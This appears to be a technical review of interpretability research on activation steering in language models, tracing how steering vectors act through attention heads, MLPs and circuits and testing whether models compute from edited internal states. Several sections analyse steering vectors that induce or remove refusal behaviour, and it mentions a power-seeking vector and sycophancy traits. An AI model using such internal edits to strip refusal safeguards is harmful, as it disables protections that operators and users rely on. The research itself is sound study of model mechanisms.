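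Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring normalisation is a strong assumption. To support it, they trained a new vector directly on y, after attention, which reached 38.8%, matching the penultimate vector. They take this as a sign that the original vector does not act through attention weights either. But because the new vector was trained separately, its score shows only how well a vector can do without attention. The insertion into a single value projection is better evidence of how the original vector works, because it uses that vector.

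### The result in Llama

This distinction matters for Llama, where a vector trained after attention reached 19.9%, about the same as the penultimate vector's 20.1%. Skip-Attn kept only about 70% of the penultimate vector's gain, so that vector does use attention, even though the reasoning applied to Qwen would imply that it bypasses it. Training after attention found a different vector that doesn't need attention. Sinii and colleagues allow for this explanation in their discussion of Llama.

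Skip-Layer scored close to the last-layer vector, which produced 36% of the penultimate-layer vector's gain. If both shares are measured relative to the unsteered model, the direct effect on the output accounts for a little over a third of the gain, the MLP for another third, and attention for the remaining 30%.

The source of that 30% within attention remains unclear. Steering any single query, key or value projection left the score near Skip-Attn. Sinii and colleagues then steered whole heads, first one at a time and then all but one, and no single head accounted for the gap. They suggest that several heads work together.

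That may be right, but the experiment would probably have given the same result unless one head dominated. If Llama's eight value projections contributed equally to the gap of about 2.5 points, each would add about 0.3 points, less than the half-point variation between runs of the full vector. A more sensitive test could add heads in growing groups, starting with those whose outputs change most, until the score reaches that of full steering.

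The results for attention already differ between the two models, even though both use vectors from the same kind of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a vector for any change that leads to a correct answer, including a better opening word. A difference-in-means vector contains whatever separates two sets of prompts, and its effect could be split quite differently between the direct route, attention and the MLP. A vector added at a middle layer also passes through many more blocks where it can change the attention pattern.

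### Splitting the effect on fixed text

Accuracy is a natural measure for vectors trained to improve it, but it is a coarse way to compare routes. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so two routes could produce quite different text and have the same accuracy. A single early word can also decide whether an answer is right. The six benchmarks count equally in the average, although some are small. The AIME sets have 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.6 points, about twice the contribution per projection estimated above for Llama.

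For the last block, there is a more precise alternative that needs only two forward passes on the same text. With a single block, the exact sum for the induced shift has just three terms: the vector αs, the change Δa in attention's output and the change Δb in the MLP's output. If r is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the steered stream, the three parts contribute

u(t) · αs / r, u(t) · Δa / r and u(t) · Δb / r

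to the logit of token t, once u(t) includes the learned scaling in the final normalisation. What remains is the change from dividing the original stream by r instead of its unsteered value. It often matters little, because it rescales all of the original logits together.

Applying this to the first token of each answer would show how much of the rise in "To" comes directly from the vector and how much comes from attention or the MLP. It would also work for a single value projection in Llama, where a 0.3-point change in accuracy would be indistinguishable from noise but a change of 0.3 in a logit would be easy to measure.

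## Tracing a mid-network intervention through attention and MLP layers

A vector added at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B passes through eleven blocks on its way to the output. Each block has eight attention heads and an MLP, and any of them can respond to the vector itself or to the changes it caused in the output of earlier components. This creates far too many routes to test by moving the vector from point to point, as Sinii and colleagues did within the last block. Cheng and colleagues instead estimated the importance of every connection between components, kept the most important ones, and checked whether their refusal vector still worked through those alone.

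### Scoring every connection

An edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one. Queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. In Gemma, the injected vector has 188 outgoing edges: 176 to query, key and value inputs, 11 to MLPs and one to the unembedding. The edges between components bring the total to 8,790.

Patching each edge's steered signal into an unsteered run would measure its importance directly, but for Qwen 3 8B this would take 195,865 runs per text. Edge attribution patching estimates the result from gradients instead. If u is the upstream component's output, v the input it feeds and m a score for the model's output, then

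change in m ≈ (steered u − unsteered u) · ∂m/∂v

A single backward pass supplies the gradients for all edges, but a gradient is only accurate for small changes. Suppose m stays flat up to 40% of the dose, rises by 6 between 40% and 60%, and is flat again after that. The gradient is zero at both ends, so the estimate misses the whole effect. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging over intermediate doses:

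score = (steered u − unsteered u) · average of ∂m/∂v at 5%, 15%, …, 95% of the dose

In the example, two of the ten doses fall on the slope, where m rises by 30 per full dose. The average rate over all ten doses is 6, which is correct. The combined method is called EAP-IG.

Earlier work used EAP-IG on pairs of contrasting prompts with one-token answers. To adapt it to steering, Cheng and colleagues used teacher forcing on the steered model's own answer. At each position, they compared the top-ranked tokens from the steered and unsteered runs, and skipped the position if they matched. Otherwise, m was the logit of the steered run's top token minus that of the unsteered run's top token. An edge's final score is its average score over the remaining positions in all the answers.

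They also ran the procedure on the unsteered model's answers with the roles reversed, which measures movement away from the steered behaviour. Steering had succeeded on every prompt they used, so the scores can't explain failures.

### The circuit for refusal steering

A circuit is a set of edges that forms complete paths from the injection to the output. Cheng and colleagues built circuits of different sizes from the top-scoring edges, discarding any that led nowhere. They then steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and computed

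faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the score with only the circuit active, m(M) the score of the fully steered model and m(∅) that of the unsteered one. If steering raises m from −4 to 6 and the circuit alone raises it to 4.5, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85, the level they required.

The table gives the size of these circuits for the difference-in-means vectors and the share of edges that lead to query or key inputs. The strongest edges are the top 100, 1,000 and 1,500 by score, roughly a tenth of each circuit.

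| Model | All edges after injection | Edges needed for 0.85 | Query/key share, all edges | Query/key share, circuit | Query/key share, strongest edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 (10%) | 69% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) | 78% | 44% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) | 81% | 44% | 6% |

Random circuits twice this size had a faithfulness below 0.1, but this is a weak control because a random selection of edges breaks most paths. A better control is the complement, which is all the edges outside the circuit. In Gemma, the complement has about 90% of the edges, including more than half of those leaving the injection point, yet its faithfulness was close to zero.

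Most of the effect passes through a minority of the edges, but 16,100 edges is still a large circuit. The prompts for choosing the edges and for testing them came from the same two test sets, which may make the circuits look slightly better than they are. Faithfulness also measures only token preferences on fixed text, so a circuit that recovers 85% of the logit difference won't necessarily produce 85% of the refusals when the model writes freely.

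### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama at the same layers. One raises the probability of answers that show the desired behaviour, and the other raises it relative to answers that don't. The cosines between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but any two of their circuits shared about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's edges. Two random sets that each contained 10% of all edges would share about 10%.

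Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through a circuit found for one of the others. This is stronger evidence that the circuits are similar than their overlap is, since two circuits could share 90% of their edges and still differ in the few that matter most.

Vectors pointing in quite different directions therefore seem to act through much the same route. Some of this similarity was likely to appear anyway, because all three vectors produce the same behaviour on the same requests, often in similar words, so the edges nearest the output would tend to coincide. The trained vectors were also not fully independent of the first one, because the model generated some of their training text under difference-in-means steering.

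The experiment also lacks a control vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as humour, injected at the same layer. If that vector's circuit overlapped just as much, the shared edges would carry the effect of any vector injected at that layer, rather than being specific to refusal. Comparing against a random circuit can't rule this out.

### What attention heads add

The strongest edges mostly lead to MLPs (50% to 56% in the three models), to attention values (16% to 32%) and directly to the unembedding (8% to 34%). Hardly any lead to queries or keys. This agrees with the one-block insertions in Qwen, where Sinii and colleagues found that the vector acted through the OV path.

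Their calculation, which showed that attention adds the same constant vector at every position, ignored the normalisation before attention. Cheng and colleagues included it. Let h(j) be the unsteered residual stream at position j, r(j) the number by which normalisation divides the steered stream there, and γ the learned scaling that normalisation applies to each coordinate. If the head gives position j the weight a(j), its output is

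Σ a(j) W_O W_V (γ ⊙ h(j)) / r(j) + α [Σ a(j) / r(j)] W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The first sum is the head's ordinary output, with slightly different scaling. The second part is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector,

W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s)

which they call the head's steering value vector. It depends on the steering vector and the model's weights but not on the text. Attention only affects the number in front. If a head divides its attention equally between one position with r = 1 and another with r = 2, the number is 0.75α. If it puts 90% on the first, the number is 0.95α. The direction stays the same in both cases, so including normalisation leaves the earlier result largely intact. The formula covers only the vector's direct contribution, and what earlier components wrote in response to the vector adds further changes that do depend on the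 text.

Applying the logit lens to a steering value vector gives an idea of what a head contributes. One head in layer 16 of Gemma promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" for all three refusal vectors. For the vector trained on desired answers, a head in layer 15 promoted "seriously" and "never", and one in layer 23 promoted the beginnings of "wouldn't", "don't" and "isn't". This vector's own top tokens were unrelated to refusal, so the heads seem to turn it into something more readable.

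These words are a selection from each head's top 20 tokens. The full lists also include code fragments such as "DockStyle" and "jButton", and someone looking for words about refusal could probably find a few in many lists of 20. The repeated theme in the layer-16 head is harder to explain this way. Even for that head, though, much of the effect may come from later MLPs that process its output, and the lens leaves those MLPs out.

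One head in layer 17 had a large negative score, meaning it worked against the vector. Its top tokens made no sense until Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of its steering value vector, after which they were words related to harm. They conclude that the head removes these concepts during steering, perhaps because representing a concept in some heads forces others to represent its opposite.

### Blocking one route at a time

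Because edge scores are estimates, Cheng and colleagues also blocked whole classes of routes while the model generated its answers. To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model twice for each new token. They recorded the weights for the text so far in a first run without steering, then used those weights in a second run with steering. They froze the value vectors in the same way.

They also blocked only the vector's direct contributions by subtracting it from the inputs to the value projections or to the MLPs, while leaving in place whatever earlier components had written in response to it. These tests used the same difference-in-means vectors as before and covered both inducing and removing refusal.

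| What they blocked | Average loss, percentage points | Range over six tests | Share of the full steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights (QK) | 8.83 | 3 to 15 | 10% |
| All changes in attention values (OV) | 64 | 47 to 96 | 72% |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47 | 17 to 86 | 53% |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLPs | 45.17 | 23 to 76 | 51% |

The six tests cover both directions of steering in each of three models. The losses are percentage-point changes in the model's compliance rate, though the paper reports them as percentages. Steering changed this rate by about 89 points on average, and the last column divides each loss by that figure.

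The losses add up to 165 points, almost twice the effect of steering. One reason is that the second row includes the third, since freezing the values also removes the vector's direct contribution to them. Another is that many routes run in series. If an MLP responds to the vector and a later head copies that response, blocking either one loses the same part of the effect, and the sum counts it twice. A refusal may also need both attention and the MLPs to outweigh the model's original answer, in which case blocking either prevents it. Each loss measures how much steering depends on a route, so the losses are not shares of a total.

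They also don't establish whether attention or the MLPs matter more. The vector's direct contribution to values mattered more in four of the six tests, and its direct contribution to MLPs mattered more in the other two. When the vector induced refusal in Qwen, removing its direct contribution to values reduced the effect by 17 points, while removing its direct contribution to MLPs reduced it by 60. No test froze the MLPs' entire response to steering, which would be the counterpart of freezing the values.

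The scoring adds some uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues checked responses to harmless requests for stock refusal phrases and had a separate model judge whether responses to harmful requests were unsafe. Gibberish fails both tests, so they would count a block that broke the model as a loss of steering. Subtracting a random vector of equal length from the same inputs would have shown how much of the loss comes from general disruption.

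This problem affects the low figure for attention weights less, because disruption could only have made it larger. But when steering was used to remove refusal in Llama, the loss was 15 points, or 18% of the steering effect in that test, so "largely ignores" describes Gemma better than Llama. The frozen weights also came from an unsteered run on text that the steered model had written, so the experiment leaves in place any effect that steering has on attention by changing earlier words.

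### Where the intervention enters

These experiments added a single vector to the residual stream at every token, where it could affect queries, keys, values and MLPs. An intervention at another point can affect the output through a quite different path.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query-space steering, which adds a vector directly to the queries of attention heads. If r is the added vector, λ its strength, k(j) the key at position j and d the head's dimension, the attention score for position j changes by

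λ r · k(j) / √d

The values within that head stay the same, so the vector can only act by changing where the head attends. Freezing the attention weights would remove all of its effect, compared with about a tenth of the effect of refusal vectors in the residual stream.

Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that attention often moved away from the few tokens a head relies on. In an average text of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Under a vector for power-seeking, the model sometimes wrote that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza when it did. Average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks fell from 59.6% to 26.6%.

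Luo and colleagues couldn't solve the problem by preventing all shifts in attention, because removing the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in keys also removed most of the steering effect. They then removed only the directions that shift attention from the important tokens to the rest, in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. Steering scores hardly changed, and benchmark accuracy recovered to 55.5%. So attention weights can control behaviour, and at least part of the change that steers the model is separate from the change that lowers its accuracy. Luo and colleagues don't extend this explanation to residual-stream steering.

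Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, traced style and persona to a few heads. They used six traits, including humour and sycophancy, and computed difference-in-means vectors at the outputs of individual sublayers and heads as well as in the residual stream. The direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed fairly constant afterwards. Within that layer, they scored each head by

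score = (head's contribution) · (sum of all heads' contributions)

The scores add up to the squared length of the summed vector, so each score can be read as a share of that total. The same three heads had the highest scores for every trait.

Adding a vector at these heads worked better than adding one to the residual stream. For humour in Qwen, the trait score within the range of acceptable coherence averaged 60.7 at the heads and 17.8 in the residual stream after the MLP. When the prompt itself asked for the trait, setting the high-scoring heads' outputs to zero sharply reduced it, but removing random heads did not.

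The two experiments measured different things, so this result doesn't contradict the circuit of 900 edges, even though it looks much more localised. Cheng and colleagues followed an added vector forward from the injection. Izawa and colleagues looked for where the model produces the style signal when a prompt calls for it. In their comparison, the usual residual-stream vector for most traits in Qwen is added after layer 20's MLP. The three heads in that layer have already run by then, so they can't transmit the vector during the same forward pass. They are a source of the style signal and a good place to add it, but the later layers may still need many components to turn it into words.

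Three heads may also be too few. The ablation included heads from layers 15 and 19 as well as layer 20. Two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had heads of this kind in several attention layers.

### When the task is to notice the vector

In both refusal and style steering, the vector pushes the model towards the behaviour being measured. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) instead injects vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, at layer 37 of the 62-layer Gemma3-27B and asks the model whether it detected an injected thought. The answer being measured, "yes", has no obvious connection with a concept such as bread.

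The model never claimed to detect a thought without an injection. That doesn't rule out the general push towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found, because such a push would appear only with an injection. A more relevant test used the difference between two concept vectors, each of which the model could detect. In 23.3% of such pairs, the model reported a thought both when the researchers added the difference and when they subtracted it, which a single direction favouring "yes" couldn't produce.

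To find the components involved in detection, they replaced the steered output of one sublayer at a time with its unsteered average. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its steered output into an unsteered run. Replacing the output of any single attention layer made little difference, although a separate attribution analysis gave positive scores to attention in layers 39 and 61.

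They then used transcoders, which approximate an MLP with many sparse features, to examine these layers. Features they call gates promote the answer "no" and are most active without an injection. Injecting a vector, whether positive or negative, makes the gates less active. Resetting the top gates to their uninjected values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into an uninjected run raised detection to at most 25.1%, so the gates account for only part of the effect.

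Earlier features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Most respond to particular kinds of vector, and no small group was essential. Resetting all the carriers identified for the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

Both this circuit and the refusal circuit involve MLPs heavily, but for detection the MLPs have to turn many different vectors, with either sign, into the same answer, which no fixed direction can do. The importance of layer 45 for detection is therefore a poor guide to where a refusal or style vector would take effect, even in the same model.

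### Components that compensate

All of these ablations can mismeasure a component's contribution because other components may respond to its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another partly took over its role. It also found late MLPs that reduce the probability of the most likely token, and reduce it less when that token loses support. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text, and described the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

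*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) shows how misleading a single ablation can be. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", with the help of three well-studied attention heads. Removing all three reduces the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

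To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much more each head matters once the main heads are gone:

growth = (effect of removing the head when the main heads are gone) − (its effect when they are present)

Ranking heads by this growth put a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking them with EAP-IG, the method used to find the refusal circuits, did so 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is expected, since EAP-IG scores components in the intact model, where the backups do little. A steering circuit found with EAP-IG may therefore describe how the effect normally travels without predicting what happens when someone disables part of the circuit.

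Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether anything switches on at all. They studied true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons carried about half of the preference for the right answer. They varied this signal in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to that of the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component supported the right answer. For 68 of 81 components, the result was close to a straight line:

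contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. In 52 cases γ was negative, so the component worked against the signal even in the intact model. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the values at two doses in between, typically to within 9% of the component's range.

Suppose an early neuron adds 4λ to the correct answer's score and a later component adds −λ, with λ = 1 in the intact model. Setting λ to 0 lowers their combined contribution from 3 to 0, so the measured loss is 3, even though the neuron contributed 4. The later component's change from −1 to 0 accounts for the difference. This looks like repair, but the component adds −λ in both cases.

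Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights already favoured words for true or false, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. They also tested the three heads' task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The responses were linear only within the signal's natural range and levelled off beyond it. Steering vectors often push activations well outside that range.

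The counterweight account applies to steering more easily than the idea of dormant backups. Cheng and colleagues froze a route by returning it to its unsteered state, so a backup that responds to a missing signal would have had little to respond to. A counterweight would oppose the steered signal while the route was open and stop when the route was frozen. The loss from freezing the route would then understate how strong the route's effect had been. The layer-17 head that worked against the refusal vector could be a counterweight. If so, it should also oppose refusal when a harmful request triggers refusal without steering.

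A small effect from an ablation doesn't prove that later components compensated for it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that disabling the five most important heads in any one layer changed a model's detection of steering by less than 3%, and calls this consistent with self-repair. It is equally consistent with a signal spread over so many heads and layers that losing five heads matters little, even if no other component responds. The weak effect of removing single attention layers from Gemma3-27B has the same two explanations. To tell them apart, one can record the later components' outputs before and after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those outputs held at their pre-ablation values. If the ablation now has a larger effect, the later components were compensating.

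The 8.83-point loss from freezing attention weights needs a similar check. A strong refusal vector may push the model so far past the threshold for refusing that it still refuses after losing a real contribution from attention. Repeating the experiment at a steering strength that succeeds about half the time would keep the model closer to that threshold. Freezing the weights after partly blocking the value route would show whether the two routes can compensate for each other.

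## Testing whether the model computes from the injected value

Finding the components that carry a steering effect doesn't establish how they use the vector. They may use it as information about the current situation and compute what follows, or the vector may only make a particular answer more likely. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 7 and has to add 2 next. If an intervention changes the total to 8 and the model computes from that value, it should answer 10. If the next step is to double the total instead, it should answer 16. A vector that only makes "10" more likely would also give the right answer in the first case, but not in the second.

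Shih and colleagues say that an intervention changes a computational state only if later steps use the edited value according to a known rule. They first built a task where such an edit works, then checked whether ordinary steering vectors work the same way.

### Editing a hidden bit

The test uses a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Each move flips one visible bit, so the visible bits depend only on which moves occurred. The hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track it step by step.

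The rules come from two small mathematical groups, Q8 and D8. In one labelling of Q8, two of the four moves work like this:

- Move Q flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- Move T flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the two visible bits differed.

We write each state as its visible bits, a slash, and its hidden bit. Starting from 00/0, applying Q and then T gives 10/0 and then 11/1. Applying T and then Q gives 01/0 and then 11/0. Both orders end with visible bits 11, but the hidden bit is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

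Suppose the model has written 11/1, and the experimenter changes the model's internal representation of the hidden bit to 0 while the text still shows 1.

| Next move | Correct next state from 11/1, as written | Correct next state from 11/0, as edited |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 01/0 | 01/1 |
| T | 10/1 | 10/0 |

If the model computes from the edited value, it should predict a hidden bit of 1 after Q and 0 after T. An edit that only pushed the model towards 1 would lead to the wrong prediction after T.

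Shih and colleagues made the edit at layer 12, at the token where the model had written the hidden bit. They averaged the activations for each state, took the difference between the averages for the two states that share the same visible bits, and added the part of that difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace they call the register. The model's next hidden bit then matched the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. The match rate was only about 2% when they made the edit in a random 16-dimensional subspace or in one orthogonal to the register. Since there are only two possible answers, the model still followed the written state about 98% of the time in those controls.

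These controls may be weak. Projecting a vector onto a random 16-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional stream keeps only about 7% of the vector's length, so unless the researchers rescaled the random edit, it was much smaller than the real edit. Two further tests are more convincing.

The move-swap test keeps the edited state and changes the next move, using only cases where the two moves require different hidden bits. The model's prediction matched the move it was given more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. If the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer, this difference would be zero.

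Because the prompt lists all the moves in advance, an activation copied from another sequence could already contain that sequence's next state. In the conflicting-continuation test, Shih and colleagues therefore copied in activations whose original next state conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, so it was mostly applying the move to the copied state rather than repeating the other sequence's next state.

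The experiment also shows why a probe can't replace these tests. A probe could read the hidden bit at the edited token with 100% accuracy in every model, including the original Qwen model without fine-tuning, because the bit is written out as that token. But among the Qwen models, the edit redirected the next step only in the one trained to write down every state. In the original model, and in one trained to give only the final answer, agreement with the edited state stayed at chance. The edit also redirected the next step in Mistral-7B after it was trained to write down every state, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

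In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the model wrote its own states instead, the edit set the next hidden bit 90% of the time in D8 but only 66% in Q8, below the 70% threshold they had chosen in advance. The final answer followed the edited state 85% of the time in D8 and 72% in Q8. These figures include only the runs that were correct up to the edit, which were 77% of runs in D8 and 46% in Q8.

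The model does compute from the edited value, but training made this unusually easy by teaching it to write the state at a known token and use it in the next step. The edit may just make later layers process that token as if it were a different token. Refusal and tone have no such token, and no exact rule determines what should follow from changing them.

### A compact state with a scattered route

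Shih and colleagues then looked for the edges that carry the edited bit to the next prediction, where an edge is one layer's attention from one token to another. In Q8, blocking a single edge at layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the position that predicts the next hidden bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Restoring the edge brought the effect back. Blocking the next most important of the 38 candidate edges removed only 15%, and blocking attention from the visible-bits token instead made almost no difference.

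In D8, the same layer-22 edge removed only 24%. A set of four edges removed 69% on average, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers chose this set using two data samples, and the result held on eight new ones. The set did more damage than 99.6% of random four-edge sets.

The edited value is compact in both cases, since one direction is enough to change it in Q8 and two are enough in D8. A compact state can therefore affect the output through one connection or through many, so the 16,100 edges in Cheng and colleagues' refusal circuit for Qwen are not evidence against refusal steering setting a state.

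### Function vectors

For their comparison with ordinary steering, Shih and colleagues used function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced these to study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The construction has three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
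2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "dog" paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Replace one head's output at a time with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects.

The sum is the function vector, which the experimenter adds to the residual stream at the last token. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39% to 91% with shuffled examples, and from 6% to 58% with no examples. They tested only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

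A function vector's effect depends on the input, much as the effect of the register edit depends on the next move. The same English-to-Spanish vector has to produce "perro" for "dog" and "gato" for "cat", so it can't just push towards one fixed word. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Their reading is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the vector recreates the activation the model normally uses to carry out the task.

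Shih and colleagues first applied the method to the Q8 model. At layer 12, a function vector built to flip the hidden bit produced the intended next state 64% of the time, close to the register edit's 80%. But the function vector's update was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine between the two was only 0.25. Between 6% and 13% of the update's squared length lay inside the register. They conclude that steering did not write directly into the register.

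The cosine of 0.25 understates the overlap between the steering vector and the register edit. The steering vector is 2.19 times as long as the edit, so its component along the edit is about 56% of the edit's length. Steering may therefore work partly by making a weaker version of the same edit, along with large changes in other directions. Steering with that component removed would test this.

### Transplanting the natural activation

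For the main comparison, Shih and colleagues chose two settings where steering worked well: the past-tense task in Qwen2.5-7B, with the vector added at block 7, and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector added at block 8. Each of the 64 test prompts had a version with correct examples and one with the same answers shuffled.

If the vector recreates the model's natural state for the task at that block, then copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at that block only, should restore performance on the task. The steering vector should also work when scaled down to the length of the natural change, which is the difference between those two activations.

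The score is the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, scaled so that 1 is the effect of copying in the correct prompt's last-token activation at the chosen block and every later block. This copying raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by a factor of about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. Because it includes the last block, it necessarily reproduces the correct prompt's prediction for the first answer token. Its effect is a sensible unit for the score, but its success gives no evidence about where the task is located.

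| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, this block and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, this block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full dose | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| This prompt's natural change, scaled to the full dose | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, scaled to the full dose | 0.613 | 0.085 |
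| Another task's function vector, scaled to the full dose | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, scaled to the full dose | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The transplant and the scaled-down vector had almost no effect, but the full dose produced more than half of the reference gain in both models. The full dose was 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

### Why the transplant may have failed

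The natural task state may not have reached the last token by block 7 or 8. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from attention heads in later blocks, apparently blocks 16 to 18 in Qwen and block 13 in Llama. If those heads bring the task to the last token, the correct prompt's activation at block 7 can't contain much information about the task yet. After the transplant, the same heads would still attend to the shuffled examples and bring in the wrong information.

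This fits the account in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which lower layers add information from earlier examples to each example, and middle layers then combine the examples at the last token. If that account is right, a transplant at block 7 would fail even if the model has a compact representation of the task a few layers later.

Transplants at a single layer can work. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the last token's activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. They searched for the best layer, which was in the middle of the network for every model they tried. The transplant kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the examples had given, compared with 10% to 20% without it.

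The choice of layer is a more likely explanation for the difference than the shuffled examples in Shih and colleagues' prompts. Those examples can interfere after the transplant, but Hendel and colleagues also copied activations into prompts whose examples demonstrated a different task, and the model still performed the transplanted task 77% to 95% of the time. Shih and colleagues' transplant tests only block 7, so it doesn't rule out that another single block holds the task.

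The small-dose failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a roughly proportional response would produce it. Dividing the full-dose effects by 77 for Qwen and 26 for Llama gives 0.007 and 0.032. The measured values were 0.007 and 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval for Llama of −0.002 to 0.035. A threshold of the kind Janiak and colleagues found could also produce near-zero effects at small doses, but it isn't needed to explain these results.

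The multiples of 77 and 26 also depend on what the doses are compared with. They are relative to the natural change at these blocks, which is small, perhaps because the task information arrives later. Compared with what the source heads write on a correct prompt, the doses were 15 times as large in Qwen and 10 times as large in Llama, which is much less extreme but still far from natural.

Steering doesn't always need to be so strong. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for twelve tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them, so a multiplier of 1 adds the average change that the examples naturally produce. With multipliers from 0.5 to 5, the best settings gave 82% to 98% accuracy on the past-tense task.

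However, Nadaf's prompts already named the task, as in "The past tense of {X} is", so the vector needed to add less information. The vectors also contained any other differences between prompts with and without examples. Still, the results show that a vector can be effective without being dozens of times longer than a natural change, so we shouldn't assume that the ratios of 77 and 26 are typical of steering.

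### Which directions work at the same length

The last four rows of the table show whether any large change would have had the same effect. In Llama, only the vector for the intended task had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, the natural change and another task's function vector worked about as well as the intended task's vector, but a random direction had a much smaller effect.

The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector supplies the past-tense task specifically. Possibly, the shuffled examples push the model towards wrong answers, and adding a large enough vector along any direction the model commonly uses might weaken their influence. The model would then fall back on the obvious association between a verb and its past tense. This explanation could not apply if the comparison were repeated without any examples. Todd and colleagues showed that function vectors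 can work without examples, but they tested different models.

The two experiments used different tasks, blocks and doses as well as different models, so we can't conclude from them that Llama models are selective and Qwen models are not. Nadaf used the same tasks in every model and found differences between families. With steering in Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens for 92% of object-colour questions, up from 1%. With steering in the Llama base model on the first-letter task, the right answer was in the top ten for 3.5% of questions or less at every layer, even though the model often answered correctly.

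Nadaf suggests that function vectors write answer-related information into Mistral's activations, but in Llama and Gemma they redirect attention or MLPs without leaving a readable trace. Llama's low logit-lens score probably has a simpler cause. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the right answer will appear there if the model is about to produce it. But Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, and applied the lens only to the next one, so Llama may have given the answer a token or two later.

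### Adding the vector and then removing it

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly converts the vector into a task state that no longer depends on it. The experiment works as follows:

1. Add the vector αs at the usual block, at the last token of the prompt.
2. Let the next few blocks process it.
3. Subtract the same αs at a later block m, leaving in place everything the intervening blocks wrote in response.
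4. Run the remaining blocks normally and measure the effect on the answer.

The injected vector stays in the residual stream, so the shift at block m is αs + R(m), where R(m) is the sum of the responses of the blocks between the injection and m. Subtracting αs leaves only R(m). If those blocks have already set up a self-sustaining state, R(m) should be enough to maintain the effect.

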